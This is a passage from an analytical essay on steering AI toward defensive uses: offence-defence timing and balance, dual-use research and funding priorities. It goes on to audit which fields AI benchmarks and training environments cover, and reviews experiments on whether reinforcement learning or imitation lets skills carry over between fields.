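These inputs differ in how much they help attackers. A public collection of flaws could be as useful to criminals as to hospitals, while criminals would learn nothing from an approved contract. Suppose approvals and installation take 12 of the 36 months. Cutting them to four would put the defence in place after 28 months, slightly sooner than the 25% speed-up did, and would barely help attackers. On this reasoning, a funder worried about misuse should start with adoption, even though it involves the least AI.

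Forethought expects such work to gain only weeks or months for tools that companies already want to sell, but many months or even years for tools with weak commercial incentives or other obstacles. These estimates are based on judgment rather than measurement, but Forethought still thinks that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already make this work their focus.

Putting defensive research first takes up only half of Bostrom's policy, which was to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) still includes delay in the portfolio, but gives it a lower priority. One funder can speed something up alone, but a delay usually needs many people to agree, and it sets its supporters against everyone who wants the technology. In the hospital example, slowing the criminals' work by 17% would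 produce a tie without speeding up the defence.

Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that it left out the need for governments to "slow down the bad" as well as build good defences. The critics thought AI might match people in about three years and far surpass them in another three, which would leave too little time to build those defences. He discussed the objection in January 2025, and nearly two of the first three years have now passed.

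His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give hospitals a strong reason to secure their computers. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week, and the same signatures would cover every chip, so no country could exempt its own army.

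A pause of this kind would also stop defensive research that runs on the same chips. The pause would help most if the remaining defensive work were physical, such as installing air filters. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

### Research that helps both sides

Defensive and offensive work often need the same knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may also speed up attackers, and cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, the overlap in computer security is so large that armed forces can stay ready to attack by concentrating on defence.

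Dual use raises *a* in the timing condition. This defeats a defensive programme only if attackers gain enough from it, so the useful response is to choose projects with little spillover. Automatic flaw-finding is a risky choice. A ventilation system that removes airborne viruses is much safer, because it is hard to see how anyone could use it to cause harm.

Spillover can also come from the general state of knowledge. Bostrom considers a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, but under the timing condition, speeding up both equally leaves the attack ahead if it was already ahead. A defensive programme therefore has to help defence more than attack when the defenders start behind.

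### Judging defence in advance

Hiram Maxim, the inventor of an early machine gun, told a questioner that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and allowed him to publish it. American engineers then used it to design stealth bombers. Sandberg tells both stories and asks how anyone can expect to be better at predicting a technology's military effects.

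Nielsen (2024) gives five examples of technologies that some thoughtful people consider defensive and others don't. A missile shield protects a country from attack but also makes it safer for that country to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could devastate another country, but it exists to discourage attacks. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might let companies control people. Geoengineering could counter global warming but disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive overall.

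Buterin replies that concepts such as freedom also have unclear edges and remain useful. That works for a philosophy but is less help to a funder choosing among applications. Sandberg is more practical, suggesting that a technology's effects are easier to predict when the danger or benefit comes from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Prediction is harder for general-purpose technologies and for effects that pass through several stages.

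Sandberg's criteria sort Nielsen's examples quite well. The effects of the missile shield, the nuclear deterrent and the brain interface are disputed because they depend on how other people respond, whereas a vaccine acts directly on the disease. Many AI tools for science would do badly on the same criteria, since a model that reasons well about proteins is a general-purpose technology for biology. A model that only flags suspicious DNA orders would do better.

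Sandberg also argues that disagreement between funders matters less when the aim is to speed up something good. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of recognizing a valuable defensive project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. But if each has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a defensive one, there is also an 89% chance that at least one will fund the harmful project. Having many funders therefore helps only if they share warnings and take them seriously. Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent people from varied backgrounds, which would catch some of these mistakes.

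### Does more investment favour the defender?

Even a project that everyone agrees is defensive may not be enough if attackers can spend as much as defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines this with simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, growing investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

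A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and defenders do not.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if hospitals install every repair | Flaws attackers can use if hospitals install none |
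|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

As AI raises the share of flaws that each side finds from 10% to 50%, the attackers' position improves even though both sides are equally good. Above 50%, the defenders find more and more of the flaws the attackers would have used. Society is therefore worst off at 50%, and a defensive research programme that stopped there could leave people less safe than no programme if it also made the attackers better.

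The right-hand column shows why adoption matters. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that never installs security patches gets steadily more vulnerable as AI improves.

Another difficulty is that an attacker may need only one flaw. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 99% of them, attackers will find an average of one that the defenders missed, and the chance that they find at least one is 63%. If each side finds 99.9%, that chance is still about 10%. Hospitals therefore need several layers of defence, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

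Layers of defence also have to keep up with attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models the race between breaking through defences and detecting the intruder, and finds that the risk of a breach is sensitive to the relative speed of the two. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of ten layers unnoticed, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If AI raises that chance to 60%, one attempt in 165 succeeds, and the hospital needs 14 layers to be at least as safe as before. According to the paper, defenders can also slow an attack by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts. These measures take staff time but don't require better AI than the attackers have.

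Biology may be less favourable to defenders, because they cannot work through a finite list of flaws in the human body. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that having the better model may not protect the defender in such a field. It gives the example of a very capable protein model that cannot easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one.

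Defences that work against a whole class of threats avoid some of this race, because nobody needs to know in advance which threat is coming. In a scenario Buterin sets in 2042, cities already filter their air, and people wear masks or stay at home when a tester detects a new virus. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent 60% of the infections they would pass on, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Buterin also expects a vaccine within weeks, but the filters would work from the first day.

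*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that people use the "balance" between attack and defence to mean several different things, including the cost of attacking, the damage and the temptation to strike, and concludes that moving it towards defence is worthwhile whichever side is ahead. That conclusion is reasonable when each attack does limited damage. If one successful attack could kill millions of people, a small shift towards defence might still leave an unacceptable risk.

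Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be easy to make, could destroy civilization and have no practical defence. If any exist, people can be safe only by not discovering them, and d/acc offers no way to avoid the discovery. Defensive research could even lead scientists towards one. Nobody knows whether any exist, so this is a reason to choose fields carefully rather than to abandon defence.

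### Speeding up AI in general

Another worry is that even a well-chosen defensive tool could bring powerful AI closer by attracting investment or producing techniques that others reuse. If a programme speeds up *all* AI work by the same factor, both sides of the timing condition shrink proportionally and the order stays the same. But this leaves less time for everything AI does not speed up, such as passing laws or training hospital staff.

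Forethought separates tools that are peripheral to AI progress from tools that could feed back into it. A peripheral tool, such as an automated negotiator, might speed up AI progress by increasing excitement about AI, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from more central work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. For tools that could have larger effects, such as those that automate research, it would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the value of the extra time people would have to prepare if nobody built it.

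This is the right comparison, but Forethought lacks the numbers to make it. The answer also depends on how bad someone thinks faster AI would be. Someone who expects a year's delay to make little difference would approve almost any useful defensive tool, while someone who thinks each extra month greatly improves humanity's chances would reject many tools for automating safety research, even though these directly address the danger that worries them most.

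The opposite objection is that the effort will achieve nothing because companies or better models will soon catch up. If a funder pays for a hospital security tool, a company that was about to build one may build something else. Forethought recommends choosing tools that the market neglects and work that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments on biological timescales. It also notes that a lead of only a few months can be valuable if the attack comes during those months. Both replies are sound, but choosing the right months requires forecasting *A*.

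### Build general capability first

One rival policy would put nearly everything into making AI more capable and let every field benefit. A sufficiently capable model could learn frailty nutrition, vaccine design and computer security without a separate programme for each. Specialized tools also often don't last. Forethought itself notes that deep learning made earlier machine translation tools obsolete. On this view, money spent now on defensive datasets would pay for work that a later model could do for almost nothing.

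Bostrom gave another argument for this policy in the paper that introduced differential technology development. He thought humanity would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and that getting it early would help with other dangers. For example, it could shorten the time between inventing a dangerous nanotechnology and deploying a defence against it. Sandberg adds that a world without such help faces risks every year. If those risks amount to 0.2% a year, waiting 20 years for superintelligence lowers the chance of survival by about 3.9 percentage points. Hurrying would then be worthwhile only if it raised the risk from the arrival of superintelligence by less than 3.9 points.

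The hospital example supports Bostrom's point if AI speeds up everything equally. If all the work goes ten times faster, the attack takes 3 months and the defence 3.6, so the period of danger shrinks from 6 months to about 18 days. But if the 12 months of approvals and installation can't be shortened, only 3 months of the criminals' work can't be sped up, and the rest goes ten times faster, the attack arrives after 5.7 months and the defence after 14.4. The period of danger then grows to 8.7 months.

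The dispute is therefore about whether a general gain in capability speeds up deploying defences as much as developing attacks. The answer depends partly on how well skills carry over between fields, which experiments can measure, and partly on the slow steps that remain for attackers and defenders. Nielsen doubts that superintelligence would necessarily help defenders more, but he also finds it plausible that defence will be impossible without it. If so, the best policy would combine general capability with early work on the slow steps, such as factories, clinical trials and hospital contracts.

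### Leave direction to scientists

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientific self-government in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle, who work best when they can all watch one another and add a piece whenever they see where it fits. A supervisor who planned every move would waste most of their ability, because nobody at the centre knows what each person has just noticed. Scientists judge the work of their neighbours, who judge the work of theirs, so standards spread through fields that no single person understands.

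Polanyi also argued that the practical uses of discoveries are too unpredictable to plan for. In January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on a radio programme. The first atomic explosion came only months later. The Soviet censors' failure with stealth technology also supports his argument. If experts cannot recognize a weapon in a finished paper, a committee will struggle to predict which research will lead to a defence.

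The policy can also protect against shared mistakes. Suppose five approaches to a universal flu vaccine look equally good and only one will work. A panel that moves everyone to a single approach has a four-in-five chance of choosing wrongly, and in that case *d* is negative, because the panel has taken people off the approach that would have worked. Independent scientists would probably have continued to pursue all five.

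Polanyi's argument applies less well to AI, however, because scientists don't make most of the choices that determine what AI is good at. Companies buy the training tasks and set the access rules, often for commercial reasons. Leaving those choices alone would let the companies' customers set the direction. A consistent follower of Polanyi might want public money for compute and datasets that scientists could use as they liked, which would be a significant change from what happens now.

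A funder can also take a middle course by naming a goal, such as stopping airborne diseases, and letting scientists choose the methods. Sandberg argues that differential technology development preserves freedom of innovation in this way, although he adds that academic research follows funding "perhaps too readily". Biologists who would rather study soil fungi, for example, may claim a connection to pandemics to get funding.

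Settling the matter would take evidence on whether outsiders can predict useful directions better than scientists choosing for themselves. Funders could compare how often directed and undirected programmes of similar size produce something that people later use. The answer may vary by field. An outsider can easily see that cleaner air would reduce infections, but probably can't tell which branch of immunology will produce the next vaccine.

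### Rank fields by human or animal welfare

A third alternative starts from the harm that people and animals suffer now. One basis for it is the ideal of *well-ordered science* that the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one that representatives of the whole public would agree on after learning what each line of research could achieve and listening to one another's needs. Such representatives would presumably question AI developers' decision to train models on expense reports before studying the causes of falls.

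Burden of disease provides a unit for measuring this ideal, giving years in poor health more weight when the illness is more severe. A committee can use it to compare malaria with back pain, but the burden alone does not show where research will do the most good. Suppose one disease takes away 50 million healthy years annually and another takes away 5 million. If another $100 million of research would reduce the first burden by 0.1% or the second by 2%, it would save 50,000 healthy years annually if spent on the first disease and 100,000 if spent on the second, so the disease with the smaller burden should come first.

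A funder choosing fields for AI research would also have to ask how much AI would add to each one. Falls among older people may be a heavy burden, but research on nutrition for frail people might gain more from money for trials than from better AI.

Defensive research can compete in the same ranking. Eight billion people with an average of 40 healthy years ahead of them have 320 billion healthy years to lose. If the yearly risk of extinction were one in 10,000, the average annual loss would be 32 million healthy years, close to that from the larger disease in the example. At one in a million, it would be 320,000. A committee could measure the burden of malaria quite well, but it would have to guess the extinction risk, which matters most for the comparison.

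In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom goes further, arguing that preventing existential disaster should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. Counting the future generations who would never live makes the loss from extinction far larger, so even a very small risk of it can outweigh every present disease. Anyone who gives those generations little or no weight will reach a different ranking from the same facts. Better estimates of risk would not settle this part of the disagreement, because it concerns values.

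Counting animals changes the ranking again, because standard measures of disease burden include only people. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Buterin hopes that widely available meat made without animals will eliminate "the largest moral catastrophe" for which people can justly be blamed. Suppose a new farming method spared a billion hens one year of severe distress each. If each hen's year counted as a hundredth of a healthy human year, the benefit would equal 10 million human years, and if it counted as a ten-thousandth, 100,000.

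For people alive today, the ranking depends on how much harm another dollar of research would prevent in each field, including harm from rare disasters. For animals, it also depends on which species can suffer and how intensely. AI could help biologists study both questions about suffering, but neither has the known correct answers that developers look for in a training task.

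## Which fields AI benchmarks cover

An *audit* of benchmarks sorts their tasks by field and counts them, to show which fields people test AI on. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) audited 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and compared them with the jobs people do in the United States.

### How the audit sorted tasks

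The categories come from O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and their tasks. Wang and colleagues arranged these in a tree, with 23 job families such as "Legal" and "Management" at the top and occupations and tasks below. A second tree sorts work into 41 activities, such as getting information and working with computers. The team had the language model GPT-5 read the text of each benchmark task and list every branch it belonged to. For example, the model might file the task of repairing a payroll program under both computing and finance.

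Many tasks in the larger benchmarks closely resemble one another, so the team sampled them in batches of five until new batches stopped adding new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks for the model to sort. Sampling saves money but changes how much each benchmark counts. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) hold 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample, so sorting every task could give quite different shares.

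Two people reviewed 90 of the model's decisions and agreed with it on 90.9% of job families and 89.3% of activities. The appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. In both checks, reviewers disagreed with the model on roughly one task in ten. Some disagreements have no right answer, since "build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or to computing. Errors at this rate could easily double or halve a very small share, but they could not create a large lead for one field unless nearly all of them moved tasks into that field.

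### What the audit found

The benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, but a family counts as covered if it has just one task. Most of the tasks are in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment.

Software engineering benchmarks alone supply 2,572 of the 10,288 sampled tasks, or 25%. Computing and mathematics occupations make up 7.6% of employment, so a proportional share for the whole family would be about 780 tasks. Software engineering alone has about 3.3 times that many. The true ratio is probably higher, because some of the science and office benchmarks also consist largely of programming.

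Few benchmark examples come from management (1.4%), legal work (0.3%), or architecture and engineering (0.7%). People in these fields do most of their work on computers (88%, 70% and 71%, respectively), so a lack of robots can't explain the shortage. Benchmarks also concentrate on two work activities, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely leave out dealing with other people.

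The audit shows that testing is skewed, but not that the skew causes AI to progress unevenly. Developers may test and train on software for the same reason, such as profit, in which case another hundred legal benchmarks might change little. The skew would also matter less if coding skill carries over to other work, which experiments would have to test.

People who build benchmarks think benchmarks influence AI progress. A talk abstract published by AstroAI, a research group at Harvard, credits Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, with helping to drive rapid progress in coding agents. It argues that leading companies optimize for what the benchmark measures. This is plausible, but the talk promoted a successor to Terminal-Bench, and those companies had strong reasons to improve at coding anyway.

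### Which sciences the science benchmarks test

Employment is a poor measure of how much benchmarks should cover science, because so few people work as scientists that benchmarks matching the labour market would hardly test science at all. The audit's eight science benchmarks supply 1,205 tasks, about 12% of the sample, which is more than science's share of employment. But some of these benchmarks are about computing. For example, MLGym tests machine-learning research, and CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the computational results of published papers.

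Two benchmarks from 2026 aim to cover a wider range of sciences. One is Terminal-Bench-Science, the successor promoted in the talk, which has 70 tasks drawn from researchers' own work. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* lists how many tasks are in each field and gives some examples. In one task, an agent must work out from satellite images how 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained. In another, it must prove a mathematical inequality in the proof checker Lean.

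The second benchmark, *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), contains 98 tasks in four laboratory sciences, many of them built on data from published experiments. In one, an agent gets 26 worksheets of measurements on ruthenium oxide catalysts and has to decide which of five explanations best accounts for differences in how long the catalysts last.

Older question sets are simpler in format. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, describes GPQA in its catalogue of scientific benchmarks as a multiple-choice test that is hard to pass even with web access. LAB-Bench asks mostly multiple-choice questions about practical biology.

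| Benchmark | Sciences tested | Kind of task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Life (19 tasks), physical (17), mathematical (17), engineering (9), Earth (8) | Data analysis, simulation, modelling and proof | A program tests the files the agent produces |
| SciWorkBench | Biology, chemistry, materials science, physics (98 tasks in all) | Analysing experimental data and drawing a conclusion | An AI grader applies criteria written by experts |
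| GPQA | Biology, physics, chemistry | Expert-level multiple-choice questions | Comparison with the correct answer |
| LAB-Bench | Biology (1,970 questions) | Mostly multiple-choice questions on laboratory skills | Mostly comparison with the correct answer |
| MLE-bench, MLGym, PaperBench | Machine learning | Building models and replicating papers | Varies |

Biology, chemistry and physics appear repeatedly in the table, while Earth science appears only once and social science not at all. The MLCommons catalogue is broader, with tests for mapping the sea floor from sonar, detecting unusual rises in sea level and locating rodents by their calls. But these tests are mostly for systems that make one kind of prediction, so a good score is weak evidence that an agent can help with a whole project.

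The kind of task may matter more than the field. According to *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), most benchmarks for science agents fix the data before the agent starts, so they can't test whether the agent would choose good experiments. A nutritionist could learn from Terminal-Bench-Science that a model analyses medical data well and still not know whether to trust its advice on which diet to try next.

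The gap exists partly because benchmark tasks must be scored. The Stanford-led Terminal-Bench project received 920 task proposals for its science version, approved 464 for development and released 70. Reviewers required every task to be objectively verifiable, difficult for current models and scientifically realistic. The mix of fields therefore reflects who volunteered, which work a program can check and what scientists need.

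Zhang and colleagues chose a different method because they think scripts suit well-defined calculations better than open-ended analysis, which can have several defensible answers. Experts can write a test of scientific judgment, but they still tend to rely on what is easy to mark. The catalyst task gives 50 of its 100 points for auditing the data and reproducing specified numbers, and a script could check most of that work. Another 25 points are for comparing the five explanations and choosing one.

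Do the fields with more tests also get better scores? When Terminal-Bench-Science came out in August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, solves 68.1%. Its results by field, with three attempts at each task, don't follow the number of tests:

| Field | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6% |
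| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 80.4% |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 70.4% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2% |

Earth science has the fewest tasks, only eight, and almost the highest score. This is weak evidence against the idea that testing drives progress, because the sample is so small and nobody can say whether a lake problem is as hard as a chemistry problem. The speed of the improvement is more interesting, because GPT-6 Astra appeared within weeks of the benchmark and OpenAI had little time to train for it, although contributors had already been discussing tasks publicly. General improvements probably account for much of the gain.

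### The market for training tasks

Developers aim at benchmarks, but they also buy *training environments*, which are simulated settings, such as a copy of a website or an office program, where an agent practises tasks and receives a score. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. One seller Barber and Denain interviewed estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times as large as demand for benchmarks. If so, an audit of benchmarks covers the smaller part of the market.

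Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling reinforcement learning environments and found that coding environments were in the highest demand at the start of 2026. They also believe that buyers were acquiring failed start-ups for their private code.

Old code is valuable for making AI tasks because it often comes with tests that can grade a model's work. When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. A developer can remove the repair, give the broken program to a model and use the programmer's test to check the model's fix. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated project that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Managers also leave many records, but these seldom come with a test that shows whether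 a decision was right.

Two Chinese developers have published what they trained agents on, and both list more search tasks than coding tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 50,275 tasks in web search, 24,667 in software engineering, 5,908 in solving problems by running code and 4,417 in general tool use. Search makes up 59% of the total and the two kinds of coding task 36%. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, lists 150,000 search tasks and 90,000 coding tasks based on real software problems. Search questions with known answers are easy to mark, as code is. Task counts don't show how much computing each kind of task used, but they suggest that AI companies train on more than code.

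The market has since widened. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, October 2026) describes a company that sells environments for financial work. Its chief executive says that four of the top five American developers of closed models are customers and that annual revenue is running in the mid-eight figures. Halluminate tests models to find their weaknesses, then builds training tasks aimed at them. The top average score on its benchmark of 88 tasks, based on real company acquisitions, was 51%. This is a clear case of a benchmark leading to training in the same field, although it doesn't show how much the training helped.

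Later that month, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a start-up that pays professionals in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration to recreate their jobs as simulations. Snorkel AI now also lists benchmarks for legal work, insurance underwriting and manufacturing, so the audit's figure of 0.3% for law may already be out of date.

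### Ease of checking or paying customers?

Wang and colleagues think the skew comes mostly from "methodological convenience", meaning that people build benchmarks where they can easily describe a task and check the answer. They infer this from the pattern of coverage and do not test it against other explanations. The most obvious alternative explanation is demand, because software companies pay well for coding assistants, so developers might favour code even if it were hard to check.

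Software can't show whether convenience or demand better explains the choice of fields, because it is both easy to check and profitable. Mathematics is a better test because it is easy to check but has few paying customers. Developers trained on it early, as convenience predicts, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suspected a decline, which would fit demand better. Sellers have also been expanding in finance and law, where customers have money but answers often need an expert to judge them.

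Management is evidence against the idea that demand alone determines which fields benchmarks cover. It is among the most valuable fields by total wages, and managers do most of their work on computers, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of benchmark examples. But wages are an imperfect measure of demand for AI, because a company may pay its managers well and still not want to buy an AI that replaces them.

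Convenience and demand also work together, because companies can pay experts to make a field easier to check. Plato's professionals and Halluminate's finance experts are paid to turn vague work into tasks with a score. Convenience seems to explain where developers began, and demand explains which harder fields they are now paying to make checkable. This conclusion is tentative because much of the evidence for the recent shift comes from companies' fundraising announcements. A proper test would need sales by field, which sellers have little reason to publish.

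Training models on laboratory science is more expensive than training them on coding. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes at least several hours, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, about 13 times the estimated $2,400 of computing for a typical training task.

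Some companies are paying for experiments anyway. Periodic Labs is building a laboratory to produce experimental results for training AI in the physical sciences, and Medra plans to do the same for biology with hundreds of robots. OpenAI has had GPT-5 propose changes to laboratory protocols, receive the results and try again. Drug companies are obvious customers for this work because one successful medicine could pay for many failed experiments. Frailty nutrition has no comparable customer, so tasks in that field will probably be delayed unless a public funder or charity pays for them.

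## Experiments on whether skill in one field carries over to others

If training models on mathematics and code improved them equally in every science, the choice of training fields would matter little. Nutritionists who study frailty, for example, would get a better assistant whenever somebody paid for more coding tasks. Researchers can test for this transfer by training copies of one model on different fields and giving every copy the same exams.

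### Training on one field and testing on six

For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 automatically scored problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 3,000 problems from each field.

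Scores in mathematics, code and science tended to rise even when the training problems came from another field. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only after training on problems from the same field. The pattern was similar in both sizes of model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that further training in any field helps them use it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not vary the earlier training data.

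In research on nutrition and frailty, training a model on mathematics might help it reason about what it has read on diet and muscle loss. But reading the tables in sixty old trials is closer to the skills that needed their own training in the experiments.

A copy trained on all six sets together did about as well on each field's tests as the copy trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. In the multitask model's terms, the fields did not seem to compete. But this copy practised on 18,000 problems instead of 3,000. A developer with a fixed budget would have to remove mathematics problems to make room for tables, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would lower mathematics scores.

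When the team trained the smaller model on a harder selection of mathematics problems, its score on the AIME competition was higher (21.7% instead of 15.8%), but its score on a test of simple programming was lower (73.1% instead of 82.3%).

Later experiments disagree about which field is best to train on. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used six similar fields and found mathematics among the least transferable. Training on 1,000 table problems raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on 1,000 mathematics problems raised them by 5.0. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found nearly the opposite across four fields. Training on mathematics helped the other three most, and training on those three did not help mathematics. This study included code, database queries and general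 questions but no simulation or table-reading tests, which may explain much of the conflict. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics training barely improved answers to science questions and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

### Practising and imitating

A model can learn by reinforcement learning or by *imitation*, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce solutions written by a person or another model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using only mathematics problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning and another to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same collection of problems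 and added Google's Gemma-3-12B.

| Test | Model and year | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Qwen, 2025 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| | Qwen, 2026 | 14.3% | 63.0% | 33.1% |
| | Gemma, 2026 | 25.9% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Qwen, 2025 | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| | Qwen, 2026 | 42.4% | 56.1% | 47.3% |
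| | Gemma, 2026 | 38.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Qwen, 2025 | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| | Qwen, 2026 | 29.4% | 18.8% | 35.3% |
| | Gemma, 2026 | 30.5% | 8.9% | 30.8% |

In a 2025 study by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning and imitation both raised a model's science score by more than 13 points, but imitation damaged other skills. Programming got worse, and success at following precise instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The researchers concluded that skills gained through reinforcement learning carry over well, while imitation often makes a model forget skills it already had. They saw the same pattern in more than 20 existing models, although those models also differed in data and design.

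The 2026 results cast doubt on this as a general rule. Qwen scored higher on science questions after imitation than after reinforcement learning, and both methods lowered Gemma's science score. Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning taught these copies less mathematics. It raised Gemma's AIME score by only 2.5 points, so Gemma had little new skill to carry over to other fields.

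Some apparent transfer is only a change in how a model presents its answers, because a scoring program gives no credit for an answer it cannot find. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model first scored 13% on a set of mathematics problems, largely because it ignored the answer template. Training by imitation taught it the template and raised the score to 55%. Reinforcement learning then added 10 points, which more probably reflect better mathematics. Presentation can also make a model appear to lose skill. In the 2026 comparison, the Qwen copy trained by imitation fell from 42.2% to 0% on a second science test. It probably ran out of space or answered in the wrong form, since it is unlikely to have forgotten all that science while improving on GPQA.

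### Why the two methods might transfer differently

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the difference through the strategies a model uses. Suppose a model uses estimation on 50% of problems, algebra on 30% and a case-by-case search on 20%. Only algebra and search solve the training problems. Reinforcement learning rewards both and keeps their original 3:2 ratio, so the model ends up using algebra 60% of the time and search 40%. A copy of the model trained to imitate a teacher that always uses algebra ends up using only algebra.

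Now suppose that a chemistry problem resembles the training problems but can only be solved by a search. The original model uses a search 20% of the time, the copy trained by reinforcement learning does so 40% of the time, and the copy trained to imitate a teacher never does. If the problem needs estimation instead, both trained copies fail, although the original model would use estimation half the time. If the teacher had always used searches, the copy trained to imitate it would have done best on the problem that needs a search.

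In this account, transfer depends on the model's old habits, the teacher's habits and what the new problem requires, which fits the mixed results. The proof behind it simplifies a great deal by assuming a fixed list of strategies and a model that never changes how it represents a problem. The team also examined real answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts per model at each. After reinforcement learning, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers used a strategy that the original model had not tried in its 16 attempts, though it might have with more attempts.

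If the account is right, imitation should transfer better when the examples show more strategies. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it does in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They point out that reinforcement learning had used eight solutions to each problem, while imitation had used one. In their experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation with one solution per problem did worse. Imitation matched reinforcement learning when given as many solutions, about 138,000 including wrong ones, and surpassed it with a good mixture of sources. The larger sets contained more of the rare methods.

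However, 90% of the best mixture came from a copy that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Imitation could therefore replace reinforcement learning only after reinforcement learning had supplied the examples. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that imitation can lower scores in other fields at first and raise them later, so a short experiment may make imitation look worse than it is.

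### Tasks closer to research

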